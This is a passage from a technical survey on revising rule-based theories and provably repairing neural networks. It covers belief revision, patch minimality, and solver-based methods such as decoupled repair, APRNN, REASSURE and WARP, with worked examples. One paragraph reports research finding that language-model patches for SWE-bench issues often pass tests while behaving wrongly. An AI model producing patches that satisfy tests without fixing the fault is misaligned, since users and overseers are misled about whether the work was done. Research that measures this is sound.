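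The other condition is that components act independently, meaning that an edit can switch a component off for any chosen examples while leaving it on for any others. Propositional theories allow this if the editor may attach any condition to a clause, but theories with variables often do not. Suppose a bank lends to person x for purpose y if x is solvent and y is acceptable. If Ann's car loan is approved in the examples and her boat loan is refused, changing the definition of solvency cannot separate the two, because that definition refers only to the person. The algorithm then has to consider edits to several components together. Argamon-Engelson and Koppel prove that patching theories with variables is NP-hard even when the theories contain no negation.

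When both conditions hold, the algorithm can visit the open components one at a time and never has to return to one. For each one, it uses the stability test to list the examples for which the component must be off and those for which it must stay on, then writes a condition that separates the two lists.

This freedom makes a patch easier to find but gives less reason to trust it. An editor who can attach any condition to a clause can fit almost any set of labels, including wrong ones. Argamon-Engelson and Koppel express this using the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a class of models can fit no matter how they are labeled. With such unrestricted edits, the VC dimension can be as large as the number of possible examples, so a perfect fit to the examples is weak evidence of how the patch will handle other inputs.

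### Finding the best patch

An engineer who cannot satisfy every example will usually want the most accurate revision. Greiner (1999), in *The complexity of theory revision*, shows that the main obstacle to finding it is computation rather than data. Under conditions he describes, a polynomial number of labelled queries is enough to identify a theory close to the best. But unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no polynomial-time algorithm can find the best theory, even when given the exact frequency of each query. Getting close to the best accuracy is also hard, except in some simple cases.

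Rule order can add to the difficulty. In the programming language Prolog, an operator called the cut stops the search for further answers, so moving a rule can change the output. In a companion paper summarised by Siemens Corporate Research, Greiner proves that finding the most accurate order is intractable even for propositional rules. No efficient algorithm can guarantee an order whose accuracy is within a factor of n^γ of the best, where n is the number of rules and γ is some positive constant.

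Practical systems therefore try each single change, adopt one that improves accuracy, and repeat until none does. Siemens built such a system, Delta, to revise rules for diagnosing faults in machines. A later version ran about 35 times faster with the same accuracy because it worked out how each change would affect the current rules' answers instead of rerunning all the rules every time. Both versions can stop at a set of rules that no single change would improve, even though two changes together would. AutoSpec had the same weakness when it could make only one edit at a time.

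Paes (2011) says that theory revision systems have not been widely used, despite several successes, mainly because their search spaces are large. *Theory revision with queries* gives a more encouraging result for algorithms that can ask questions about the correct theory instead of relying on fixed examples. The paper measures how wrong a theory is by its revision distance, the fewest additions and deletions needed to correct it. For some restricted kinds of formula, the number of questions grows polynomially with this distance but only polylogarithmically with the number of variables and the size of the theory. A large theory with few faults therefore needs few questions, if someone can answer them.

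### Three edits that enforce the same property

Even in a theory small enough to search completely, the smallest edit may not be unique. In the previous section, adding `¬unsafe-packaging` to the top clause enforced the property "never buy when the packaging is unsafe". Two other single operations also enforce it.

The first is to delete C4, the clause that predicts demand from a new market and a superior flavour. Demand then rises only for popular products with an established market, and the liability clause already blocks those purchases when the packaging is unsafe. The second is to delete `popular-product` from the liability clause, so that unsafe packaging alone leads to lawsuits. Going through all 32 inputs gives these counts:

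| Edit | Buying recommendations changed | Liability conclusions changed | Demand conclusions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add `¬unsafe-packaging` to C1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete C4 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Delete `popular-product` from C2 | 2 | 8 | 0 |

Deleting C4 is clearly worse than the other edits for changing when to buy, because it removes three purchases with safe packaging along with the two that violate the property. Choosing between the remaining edits is harder because they produce identical buying recommendations. They are equally good if only those recommendations matter, but if a lawyer also uses the theory to answer questions about lawsuits, the edit to C2 gives a different answer on eight inputs.

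Those eight changes may be improvements. If unpopular products with unsafe packaging attract lawsuits, the edit to C2 corrects the mistaken belief behind the bad recommendations. The edit to C1 would leave that belief in place and only prevent it from affecting purchases. Neither the property nor the number of changes is enough to determine which edit is right.

### What minimal change should preserve

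Philosophers and logicians have studied the same question for beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes the dominant theory, known as AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. It represents beliefs as a set K that contains all its own logical consequences. Removing a sentence p from K, written K ÷ p, must satisfy six basic postulates:

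- *Closure*: the result contains all its own consequences.
- *Success*: the result doesn't contain p, unless p is a logical truth.
- *Inclusion*: the result contains nothing that was not in K.
- *Vacuity*: if p was not in K, nothing changes.
- *Extensionality*: removing either of two logically equivalent sentences has the same result.
- *Recovery*: adding p back restores everything that was lost.

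To add a sentence that contradicts K, one first removes its negation:

    K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Recovery, the postulate that limits what a removal may lose, is the most disputed one. In one of the Encyclopedia's counterexamples, someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, learns that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had a child. A reliable source then reports that she did have a child. Recovery would bring back the beliefs in both the son and the daughter, although the novel was the only source for either.

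The AGM set is infinite, whereas a person editing rules has a finite list of sentences, called a belief base. Nebel (1996) points out in *How Hard is it to Revise a Belief Base?* that the outcome then depends on how the list is written. For example, the bases {p, q} and {p ∧ q} have the same consequences. But if an editor who can only delete whole sentences has to give up p, the first base keeps q and the second keeps nothing. Two engineers whose rule sets behave identically can therefore get different side effects from the same requirement.

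Nebel also surveys how hard it is to work out what follows from a revised base. For most methods, this problem is on the second level of the hierarchy of complexity classes, the same level as repairing a network, and he calls the general case "hopelessly infeasible". One method is fast if the sentences are Horn clauses, roughly rules without negation. It groups the sentences by priority, starts with the most important group, and keeps each group if it is consistent with the new requirement and everything kept so far. The drawback is that it discards a whole group when one of its sentences causes a conflict.

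Stephen Muggleton and Michael Bain proposed that a revision is minimal if it keeps as many of the theory's consequences as possible. Wrobel argues against this definition in *On the proper definition of minimality in specialization and theory revision*, because there may be no finite list of rules that generates the remaining consequences, and because the revision can keep conclusions after the reasons for them have gone. Suppose a theory states that Rex is a guard dog and that all guard dogs bite. If we learn that Rex is not a guard dog, the revision may remove "Rex is a guard dog" but keep "Rex bites", even though nothing in the theory supports it any more.

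His remaining objection is that such a revision can settle questions on which there is no evidence. If the theory contains a statement f, it also contains "f or it will rain tomorrow" and "f or it will not rain tomorrow". These two imply f, so removing f means giving up at least one of them, but keeping as much as possible means retaining the other. Adding "not f" to the one that remains then implies either that it will rain or that it will not. The same argument works for every other question, so the revised theory contains an answer to all of them.

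Wrobel's alternative allows the new theory to contain only old clauses and more specific versions of individual old clauses. To remove "Rex bites", his method traces the proof and can either restrict the rule to "all guard dogs except Rex bite" or withdraw the claim that Rex is a guard dog. In the second case, it adds "if Rex bites, he is a guard dog", so the claim returns if Rex is later found to bite. This satisfies Recovery, but Wrobel concedes that such clauses are largely uninteresting unless someone restores the removed fact.

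The two definitions also differ on side effects. If the theory also has a rule that anything that bites needs a muzzle, making an exception for Rex removes the conclusion that he needs one. Muggleton and Bain's definition would keep that conclusion, because keeping it does not bring back the conclusion that Rex bites. Wrobel accepts the loss. A preserved set makes the choice explicit, since an engineer who wants to keep the muzzle conclusion can list it there, but someone has to think of it beforehand.

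AGM and Wrobel's definitions are based on ordinary logic, in which adding a sentence never removes a conclusion. With rules that treat unsupported conclusions as false, adding a sentence can remove a conclusion. In *Belief Base Change Operations for Answer Set Programming*, Krümpelmann and Kern-Isberner show that many of the postulates for belief bases still apply to such rules.

### How effects spread

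A change to the definition of a predicate affects every clause that uses it. One can contain the effect by unfolding, which means replacing a literal with the bodies of the clauses that define it. Unfolding `increased-demand` turns the top clause of the share-buying theory into two:

    buy-stock ← popular-product ∧ established-market ∧ ¬product-liability
    buy-stock ← new-market ∧ superior-flavor ∧ ¬product-liability

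Deleting the second of these clauses changes the same five buying recommendations as deleting C4, but leaves all conclusions about demand unchanged. Nienhuys-Cheng and de Wolf, in *A Complete Method for Program Specialization Based on Unfolding*, consider programs without negation that derive too much. They prove that unfolding, deleting clauses and replacing clauses with more specific ones can solve every such problem that has a solution. The drawback of unfolding here is that anyone who later changes what counts as increased demand has to do so in two places.

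Recursion, where a predicate appears in its own definition, lets one small edit have many consequences. Suppose that, under a rule, computer A can reach computer B if A links directly to B or to a third computer that can reach B. If two separate chains each have 50 computers, with each computer linked to the next, adding one link from the end of the first chain to the start of the second creates 50 × 50 = 2,500 new pairs in which one computer can reach the other.

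Recursion through a negation can do more damage. Suppose an engineer decides that buying shares itself attracts lawsuits and adds this clause to the original share-buying theory:

    product-liability ← buy-stock

The theory used to recommend buying for nine inputs. If it still recommends buying for one of them, the new clause predicts lawsuits, and C1 no longer supports the purchase. If it does not, nothing predicts lawsuits, and C1 requires the purchase. Because of this loop, an answer set solver finds no consistent answer for these nine inputs, while the other 23 work as before. The theories that Koppel and colleagues revise have no such loops, nor do those that Argamon-Engelson and Koppel patch.

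### Large rule sets and ensembles of trees

Adding a condition to the top clause, as in the worked edit, blocks a forbidden outcome in a theory of any size. But the side effects get harder to predict as the theory grows, because the final conclusion can depend on more combinations of conditions than a person can follow.

Ensembles of decision trees lose the advantage more completely. In a random forest, many trees vote on the class. If 170 of 300 trees choose the wrong class for an input, correcting it takes at least 21 relabelled leaves, because relabelling one leaf changes only one vote. Each leaf covers a different region, and any other input that falls in enough of those regions may also change class.

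An input can share any combination of the 21 leaves, so there are up to 2²¹ combinations, or about two million. Whether its class changes also depends on how the other 279 trees vote. A person can still read each tree but can't tell from that what the edit will do. Like a weight in a neural network, a leaf here contributes to the answers for many inputs and rarely decides any of them alone.

### Patches that pass every test

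Computer programs are also symbolic, and an engineer can change them one line at a time, so automatic program repair offers evidence of what happens when software searches for an edit that satisfies a list of examples. GenProg, an early and influential system, deleted, copied and moved statements in a faulty program until it passed a set of tests. It reportedly produced patches for 55 of 105 bugs.

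Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined these patches. Some of the original tests had checked only whether the program exited normally, not what it produced. Once the researchers checked the output too, only 18 bugs had a GenProg patch that passed all the tests, and GenProg had correctly fixed just two. Many of the patches simply removed functionality. To show how weak the tests were, the researchers built a system called Kali that could only remove functionality. Kali found patches that passed all the tests for 27 bugs, and three of those patches were correct.

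Later systems repair far more bugs, but some of their patches still pass the tests without being correct. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) studied patches that language models wrote for reported problems in real software projects. Among the patches that passed the tests, 29.6% behaved differently from the developers' fix on some input. A difference is not always an error, but on manual inspection the researchers judged 28.6% of the differing patches to be certainly wrong.

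When the requirement is only a list of cases, symbolic edits are therefore no safer than other edits unless someone reads the patch or proves a property over all inputs.

### Conditions that no predicate describes

A rule set cannot treat two inputs differently if every available predicate has the same value on both. Suppose two companies sell unpopular products in unsafe packaging, each with a new market and a superior flavour, but one has announced safer packaging for next month. If the new requirement is to buy only that company's shares, no edit to the share-buying theory can meet it, because the theory has no predicate for the announcement.

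If the rules can refer to individuals by name, an engineer can add an exception for each failing case. Wrobel warns that a method with no other way to narrow a rule may build up very long, possibly infinite, lists of exceptions. His system lets the user set a limit beyond which it looks for a general condition to replace the list. That condition still has to come from the existing vocabulary. Until the system finds one, the edit corrects only the named cases, and the next case of the same kind will still fail.

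The alternative is to add a predicate, which means finding a way to compute it. A programmer can write a short test for a condition such as "the file is in the temporary folder". But no one knows how to write one by hand for "the photograph shows a fox squirrel", where the input is a grid of pixels. A trained network can compute such a predicate, but correcting its mistakes then means editing the network.

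## Repairing a neural network with a solver

A solver takes a list of constraints on unknown numbers and either finds values that satisfy all of them or shows that none exist. In a repair, the unknowns are the changes to the network's weights, and the constraints express the property. Solvers work best on linear programs, in which the quantity to minimise is a weighted sum of the unknowns and each constraint sets a bound on such a sum. They can find the best solution in polynomial time. But a network's output is usually not a weighted sum of the changes to its weights.

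### Coupling

Sotoudeh and Thakur explain why with a network that has one input x, one output y and three hidden units. The unit h₁ is on only when x is negative. For all other inputs the network computes:

    h₂ = ReLU(x)
    h₃ = ReLU(x − 1)
    y  = −h₂ + h₃

Between 0 and 1 only h₂ is on, so y = −x. Above 1 both units are on, and y = −x + (x − 1) = −1, a flat line.

If we now change the weight on x in h₃ from 1 to 2, the output where h₃ is on becomes −x + (2x − 1) = x − 1, so the flat line turns into a rising one. But h₃ now switches on at x = 0.5 instead of x = 1, so the new line also replaces half of the stretch where y was −x. The same weight determines both the linear function within a region and the position of the region's border, which Sotoudeh and Thakur call coupling.

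Because of coupling, the output for a fixed input can change slope as a weight varies. At x = 0.75, the output is −0.75 + ReLU(0.75w − 1), where w is the weight on x in h₃. Raising w from 1 has no effect until w reaches 4/3, where h₃ switches on and the output starts to rise steadily. A solver has to consider both the on and off cases for every affected unit and every input in the repair set. With 100 units and 10 inputs, that makes 1,000 on-or-off choices and up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations.

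Repairing even a single layer exactly is NP-hard. Sotoudeh and Thakur cite Goldberger and colleagues for this, but Goldberger and colleagues only show how to turn single-layer repair into a verification problem. This means that repair is no harder than verification, which is NP-complete, but not that it is as hard.

A fast method for repairing one layer would also be a fast verifier. Suppose we want to know whether any input in a given range makes a network produce a certain output. We can add a new layer in front of the network and always give it the number 1, so that its weights become the old network's inputs. (Shifting the range to positive numbers ensures that ReLU doesn't change them.) We then look for a repair of the new layer that keeps its weights within the given range and produces that output. Such a repair exists exactly when such an input does.

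### The last layer

No hidden units come after the last layer, so changing its weights can't switch any of them on or off. Goldberger and colleagues use this to repair a network with two hidden units. For the input (3, 4), the hidden units have the values 0 and 2, and the outputs are −2 and 2, so the network chooses the second class. Write w₁ to w₄ for the changes to the last layer's weights. Then:

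    y₁ = 0·(1 + w₁) + 2·(−1 + w₃)
    y₂ = 0·(−1 + w₂) + 2·(1 + w₄)

Making y₁ at least as large as y₂ requires w₃ − w₄ ≥ 2. Minimizing the largest single change (the L∞ norm) gives w₃ = 1 and w₄ = −1. Both outputs are then 0, so an engineer who wants y₁ to be clearly larger than y₂ must add a margin to the constraint.

The problem can be written as a linear program when the aim is to minimise the sum of the absolute changes (the L₁ norm), although Goldberger and colleagues say that they cannot write it as one. The standard method adds an unknown tᵢ for each change wᵢ, requires −tᵢ ≤ wᵢ ≤ tᵢ, and minimises the sum of the tᵢ.

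They tested last-layer repair on watermarks, which are secret inputs that a network's owner trains it to label in an unexpected way so that the owner can recognise copies later. Their network read handwritten digits and had 150 hidden units and 100 watermarks. The repair had to change the network's labels for some of the watermarks. The table gives the network's average accuracy on ordinary digits after the repair.

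| Watermarks to remove | Smallest L∞ change | Smallest L₁ change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 97% |
| 1 | 87% | 94% |
| 5 | 59% | 86% |
| 25 | 9% | not tested |
| 100 | 5% | not tested |

Guessing at random would get about 10% right. Yet each of these repairs was the smallest possible by its own measure. In the example that Goldberger and colleagues plot, the L∞ repair slightly changed nearly all of the 1,500 weights in the last layer, while the L₁ repair changed only one. The L₁ repairs reduced accuracy less on average, but their effects were less predictable. One removed a single watermark and reduced accuracy to 56%. Another was supposed to remove five watermarks but removed 80, with no significant loss of accuracy.

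Goldberger and colleagues also used a counterexample-guided loop to try to make a network from the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system satisfy a safety property over a region of inputs. They stopped the loop after several days, while the verifier was still checking the third repair. The counterexamples found by then were far apart, so the fault was probably not confined to a small area.

### Separating a unit's two roles

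Sotoudeh and Thakur found a way to repair any layer with a linear program, at the price of changing the kind of network. Their decoupled network consists of two copies of the original. It processes an input x as follows:

1. Run the first copy on x and record which hidden units are on. The repair never changes this copy.
2. Run the second copy on x. Each hidden unit passes on its sum, even a negative one, if the matching unit in the first copy was on. Otherwise it passes on zero.
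3. Return the output of the second copy.

Before any repair, the two copies have the same weights and the decoupled network behaves exactly like the original. The solver then changes weights only in the second copy, where they no longer affect which units are on. For a network with three layers of weights, and leaving out the biases, the output is:

    N(x) = W₃ · D₂(x) · W₂ · D₁(x) · W₁ · x

Here W₁, W₂ and W₃ are the weight matrices of the second copy, and D₁(x) and D₂(x) are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. For a given x, everything except the weights is a fixed number. If only W₂ changes, by an amount Δ, the output changes by W₃·D₂(x)·Δ·D₁(x)·W₁·x, which is a weighted sum of the entries of Δ. If W₁ and W₂ both changed, the formula would contain products of unknowns and would no longer be linear. So the method repairs one layer at a time,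 and for that layer this equation is exact:

    N′(x) = N(x) + J(x)·Δ

J(x) is the Jacobian, a table of how fast each output changes with each weight in the layer. Standard training software can compute it. Each input in the repair set contributes a few linear constraints on N′(x), and the solver finds the smallest Δ that satisfies all of them. If the solver shows that no such Δ exists, that proves no change to that layer of the decoupled network can work.

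The method also handles activation functions with no straight pieces. For these functions, each unit in the second copy uses the tangent to the curve at the input that the matching unit in the first copy receives.

### A repair worked out by hand

The three-unit network gives y = −0.5 at x = 0.5 and y = −1 at x = 1.5. Sotoudeh and Thakur ask for an output between −1 and −0.8 at the first point and between −0.2 and 0 at the second. Let Δ₂ and Δ₃ be the changes to the weights on x in h₂ and h₃, and Δ₄ the change to the bias of h₃. Only h₂ is on at 0.5, and both units are on at 1.5, so:

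    at x = 0.5:   −1   ≤ −0.5 − 0.5·Δ₂ ≤ −0.8
    at x = 1.5:   −0.2 ≤ −1 − 1.5·Δ₂ + 1.5·Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≤ 0

The constraint at 0.5 requires Δ₂ to be between 0.6 and 1. A larger Δ₂ lowers the output at 1.5 and so requires larger changes elsewhere, which makes 0.6 the best choice. The constraint at 1.5 then becomes 1.5·Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≥ 1.7. Increasing Δ₃ raises the left side 1.5 times as much as increasing Δ₄ by the same amount, so the smallest total change uses only Δ₃ = 1.7/1.5 ≈ 1.133. The L₁ size of the repair is about 1.73.

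The repaired network meets the requirement, with outputs of exactly −0.8 and −0.2, but its output also changes everywhere else that h₂ or h₃ is on.

| Inputs | Original output | Repaired output | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | depends on h₁ only | the same | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | −x | −1.6x | grows from 0 to −0.6 |
| just above 1 to 2 | −1 | 0.533x − 1 | grows from 0.533 to 1.067 |

The property concerned two inputs, and satisfying it required changes of −0.3 and +0.8. But the output changed for every positive input, by 1.067 at x = 2 and by more for larger inputs.

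The repair also makes the function jump at x = 1, from about −1.6 to about −0.47. The original network had no such jump, because h₃ started from zero when it switched on. In the repaired network, the first copy still switches h₃ on at x = 1, but the second copy's sum there is already 1.133. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, object to decoupling because it can give two almost identical inputs quite different outputs.

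One also cannot simply copy the repaired weights back into an ordinary network. With a weight of 2.133, an ordinary h₃ would switch on at about x = 0.47. At x = 0.5 it would add 0.067 to the output, giving −0.733, which violates the property.

### Decoupled repair compared with fine-tuning

For a realistic test, Sotoudeh and Thakur returned to the image classifier SqueezeNet. They kept nine of its output classes and used 752 of the unusually difficult photographs as the repair set. They then measured how much accuracy the repaired network lost on about 500 ordinary photographs from the same classes.

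| Method | Repair set correct | Accuracy lost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled repair, best layer | 100% | 5.3 points | 8 minutes |
| Fine-tuning all layers, small batches | 100% | 15.4 points | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| Fine-tuning all layers, larger batches | 100% | 13.4 points | 2 hours 33 minutes |
| Fine-tuning one layer, stopped early | 18–19% | none | 2–3 minutes |

The comparison somewhat favours the solver, because the best layer was chosen for losing the least accuracy on the same photographs that the table reports. An engineer would have to try several layers to find it, and running all ten in sequence took more than four hours. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that, with a repair set of 400 photographs, repairing early layers could reduce accuracy much more than repairing late ones. With all 752 photographs, the solver ran out of time on one layer and proved that no repair existed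 for two others.

### From points to regions

The same construction can repair a network over a region of inputs if the network's activation functions are piecewise linear. Changing the second copy of a decoupled network does not move the borders of its linear regions. The output is linear within each linear region, so it stays inside the permitted range throughout the region if it does so at the corners, which Sotoudeh and Thakur call key points.

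In the three-unit network, suppose the output must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. This interval contains two straight pieces, one on each side of x = 1. The key points are therefore 0.5, 1.5 and two versions of 1, because the repaired function may jump there. The constraints are:

    at 0.5:               −0.8 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5·Δ₂ ≤ −0.4
    at 1, from the left:  −0.8 ≤ −1 − Δ₂ ≤ −0.4
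    at 1, from the right: −0.8 ≤ −1 − Δ₂ + Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≤ −0.4
    at 1.5:               −0.8 ≤ −1 − 1.5·Δ₂ + 1.5·Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≤ −0.4

The constraint at x = 0.5 requires Δ₂ ≥ −0.2, and the one at x = 1, approached from the left, requires Δ₂ ≤ −0.2, so Δ₂ = −0.2. This value also satisfies the other two constraints with h₃ unchanged. With this change, the output falls from −0.4 at x = 0.5 to −0.8 at x = 1, then rises to −0.7 at x = 1.5. Satisfying the four constraints proves the property for infinitely many inputs without a counterexample-guided loop.

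The number of key points limits the method. In theory, the number of linear regions can grow exponentially, and Sotoudeh and Thakur expect it to grow roughly as mⁿ for a network with m units and a property over an n-dimensional region. Their method therefore handles lines and planes through the input space but not higher-dimensional regions.

They tested the method on their foggy digits, using 100 lines from clean images to foggy ones and a classifier with 88,010 parameters. These lines produced 16,024 key points, or about 80 straight pieces per line. Fine-tuning used the same number of images, sampled at random from the lines.

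| Method | Accuracy lost on clean digits | Accuracy gained on foggy digits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled repair, layer 2 | 2.4 points | 42.9 points | 11 minutes |
| Decoupled repair, layer 3 | 5.9 points | 46.0 points | 18 seconds |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | 31.4 points | 37.7 points | 3 seconds |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 3.2 points | 60.0 points | 2 seconds |

Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that fine-tuning forgets far more than repair, but that is true only at the higher learning rate. At the lower rate, fine-tuning did better than the repair of layer 3 on both clean and foggy digits. Compared with the repair of layer 2, it lost slightly more accuracy on clean digits and gained much more on foggy ones. But fine-tuning could not provide a proof that the network is right at every point on the 100 lines. It was also unreliable, since at the higher rate, with 50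 lines, it left the network close to guessing.

The solver had a clearer advantage on an ACAS Xu network with 13,350 parameters. The safety property applied to a five-dimensional region, so the researchers repaired ten flat slices through it. The property allowed either of two pieces of advice, but a linear program can't express that choice, so for each key point they required the one the network already ranked higher. This requirement is stricter than the property, and they could satisfy it only by editing the last layer.

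The repair took 21 seconds. It corrected 5,176 of 5,466 other inputs that had violated the property and made none of 5,466 correct inputs wrong. Fine-tuning took over an hour. It corrected slightly more of the violations but made 650 of the correct inputs wrong, and it still got 181 of its own training points wrong, compared with only three for the original network. The proof covers only the ten slices, and 290 of the tested inputs elsewhere in the region still violated the property after the repair.

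### Holding units in place

APRNN, the tool described in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023), avoids the second copy. It changes the weights of an ordinary network. For each input in the repair set, it chooses whether each hidden unit is on or off and adds constraints that keep the unit in that state. If a unit receives w·x + b and is on, w and b must satisfy w·x + b ≥ 0, which is a linear constraint because x is given. While these constraints hold, the output is a linear function of the unknowns. The solver can also change the biases of all later layers, since this creates no products of unknowns.

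The same idea saves the most work when applied to a region with corners. If a unit is on at every corner, it is on throughout the region, because the sum it receives changes linearly from corner to corner. Once this holds for every unit, the network is linear over the region, so checking the corners is enough. APRNN doesn't have to list the linear regions inside the area because it moves their borders outside it.

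Tao and colleagues show the steps on this network:

    h₁ = ReLU(−x)
    h₂ = ReLU(x − 2)
    h₃ = ReLU(0.5x)
    y  = 0.5·h₁ − 0.5·h₂ + h₃ − 0.5

One of their requirements is that the output lie between 0 and 0.4 for every x from 1.5 to 3. A repair that only corrects the two ends gives about 0.35 at 1.5 and 0.40 at 3, but 0.53 at 2, because h₂ switches on there and bends the line. APRNN first changes h₂ to ReLU(0.75x − 2.25), which switches on only at 3, and changes the weight in h₃ to 1/3. It then adjusts the output layer:

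    y = 0.2·h₁ − 0.5·h₂ + 0.6·h₃ − 0.2

The output now rises in a straight line from 0.1 to 0.4. As with the decoupled network, the repair also changes the output outside the region. At x = 4, for example, the output falls from 0.5 to 0.225.

Holding units in place rules out some repairs, so APRNN can fail even when a repair exists. But the user can choose which side to hold a unit on, which allows some repairs that decoupling cannot produce. Suppose that three inputs, 2.5, 3 and 3.5, lie in the same linear region, and that the output must be at most 0.4 at 2.5, at least 0.5 at 3 and at most 0.5 at 3.5. On a straight line, the middle value would be the average of the other two, so at most 0.45. A decoupled network can't meet all three requirements because its output stays on a straight line between these points, but APRNN can bend the line by putting a border between them.

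The tool worked on much larger networks than SqueezeNet. Tao and colleagues repaired 50 misclassified photographs at a time in the image classifiers ResNet152, with 60 million parameters, and VGG19, with 144 million. Each repair took between half an hour and just over an hour and lowered accuracy on 50,000 ordinary photographs by at most 1.33 points. Their implementation of decoupled repair ran out of memory on both networks.

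APRNN also repaired the ACAS Xu network over its entire valid input space. Tao and colleagues divided the space into 27,600 small five-dimensional pieces and required the network to satisfy five safety properties on all of them. The solver took 102 seconds. This guarantee is far stronger than one for ten slices, but it covers only the five properties. The network's advice may still change in situations where several choices are safe.

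In high dimensions, a region described by its corners may not contain all the inputs an engineer cares about. Tao and colleagues took five foggy pictures of the digit 8 and rotated each to seven angles between −30° and 30°. The seven versions of each picture were the corners of a region, and APRNN repaired the network so that it provably classifies every point in each region as an 8. But the points between two corners are blends of two rotated pictures, like a double exposure, and not the picture at an angle in between. The proof therefore doesn't cover the angles in between, but in a separate test at every whole degree, accuracy rose from 36% to 99%.

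A solver can also enclose each unit's output between two straight lines and require the property to hold for every value between them, without making the network linear over the region. Verifiers often use this technique, called linear relaxation, because it allows a unit to switch on or off within the region. The enclosure also contains values that the unit never takes, so the solver may reject a good repair. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest using such approximations to extend region repair to curved activation functions. They also report that approximations designed for small neighbourhoods of single inputs became too loose on the larger regions in their experiments.

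### Adding a local patch

All the repairs so far change weights that many inputs use, so none of them can guarantee that outputs for distant inputs stay the same. Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, provides this guarantee by keeping the original weights and adding a small patch network that is active only in the linear region containing the faulty input.

Their example has two inputs between 0 and 1 and this output:

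    y = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

The property requires y to stay between 0 and 2. It fails only where both units are on. In that region, y = 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, which reaches 3 at the corner (1, 1). REASSURE searches for a linear function p to add to the output within this region. Fu and Li give p = −0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, which meets the upper limit but lowers the output to −0.3 at the corner (0.2, 0.4). The function p = 0.25 − 1.25x₁ meets both limits, and its largest change in the region is 1, the smallest possible.

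The method then has to confine p to the region. The region has a border for each linear condition that defines it, such as 2x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0. For each border, the patch contains two ReLU units that together give 1 on the inner side and fall steeply to 0 on the outer side. Another unit adds up these signals and subtracts one less than their number. The result, g, is 1 if all the conditions hold and 0 if any of them clearly fails. The final patch combines g with p:

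    patch = ReLU(p + K·g − K) − ReLU(−p + K·g − K)

K is at least as large as the maximum value of p. Inside the region, g is 1, so the K terms cancel and the patch equals p. Where g is 0, both ReLU terms are zero, so the patch has no effect. Just outside the border, the patch fades from p to zero, so the repaired function has no jumps.

This is close to editing a rule. The signal g acts as the body of a clause whose literals are linear conditions on the input, and the patch is an exception that applies only when the body is true. Apart from a thin strip along the border, the region has the same role as the disabling set of a rule edit. Fu and Li prove that, if the signals fall steeply enough, outputs in regions that don't touch the patched one stay exactly the same, and neighbouring regions that satisfied the property still do. They also prove that the patch keeps the largest change in output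 as small as possible, which is a guarantee about behaviour rather than weights.

In the tests, fine-tuning ran until it had corrected the whole repair set. The table shows the accuracy of a digit classifier that started at 98.0% and of a network for photographs, with about 60 million parameters, that started at 83.1%.

| Method | Digits, 100 errors repaired | Photographs, 50 errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
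| REASSURE | 99.0% | 81.3% |
| Retraining with the original data | 99.0% | 82.1%, with 4% of the errors left |
| Fine-tuning | 81.9% | 66.9% |
| Decoupled repair | 96.1% | 68.9% |

The 100 digit errors came from the 10,000-image test set itself, so correcting only those errors raises accuracy by exactly one percentage point. This gain doesn't mean that REASSURE improved the classifier in general. For the photographs, Fu and Li attached the patch to a late layer to keep the computation manageable. As a result, the change is guaranteed to be local only in the space of features that the network computes from the images, not in the space of images.

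Tao and colleagues tested generalization directly by repairing three networks to classify 100 foggy digits correctly. The figures here are for the largest network, which had nine layers. For comparison, they included a lookup table that stores the 100 right answers and leaves the network unchanged.

| Method | Accuracy lost on clean digits | Accuracy gained on other foggy digits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
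| APRNN | 1.4 points | 24.7 points | 6 minutes |
| Decoupled repair | 3.9 points | 6.6 points | 15 seconds |
| REASSURE | none | none | 4 hours 16 minutes |
| Lookup table | none | none | under 1 second |

REASSURE did no better than the lookup table because the linear region around a 784-pixel picture is so small that it seldom contains another picture. A patch to that region therefore seldom corrects other foggy digits, which is an extreme case of the tension between generalization and locality.

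Patches also make the network larger. Fu and Li added only 66 parameters per patched region to a collision-avoidance network with three inputs and about 3,000 parameters. Tao and colleagues calculate that each patched region adds 164,851 parameters to a digit classifier that has 89,610. When they patched 500 regions of a similar network, it grew to 318 million parameters and took a minute to process one image.

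They also dispute the claim that REASSURE always satisfies the property. If two faulty inputs in one linear region have requirements that no single linear function can meet, the tool returns an incorrect network instead of reporting failure. Errors can also occur on the border between two neighbouring regions with different requirements.

### Repairing a language classifier

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are harder to repair because they are large and their inputs are pieces of text rather than points in a low-dimensional space. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *WARP* that earlier provable repairs of Transformers changed only the final classification layer, which has one row of weights per class. In a model with two classes and 768 numbers per layer, a common size, that layer has 1,536 weights, which may be too few to satisfy many constraints at once.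 WARP instead repairs the layer before it, which would have 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights in such a model.

This choice brings back coupling, because an activation function now lies between the repaired layer and the output. WARP uses the same formula as decoupled repair, the old output plus a Jacobian times the change in weights, but applies it to the ordinary network, where it is only an approximation. In the three-unit network at x = 0.75, for example, the formula would predict that changing the weight in h₃ has no effect, since h₃ is off, but the output starts to rise once the weight passes 4/3.

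The property concerns what Hsu and colleagues call the gap, the score of the right class minus the highest score of any other class. A positive gap means that the classification is right. For the repair set, WARP aims for a gap of at least γₛ, and for the preserved set a gap of at least γₕ in favour of the class that the model already chose. It then repeats these steps:

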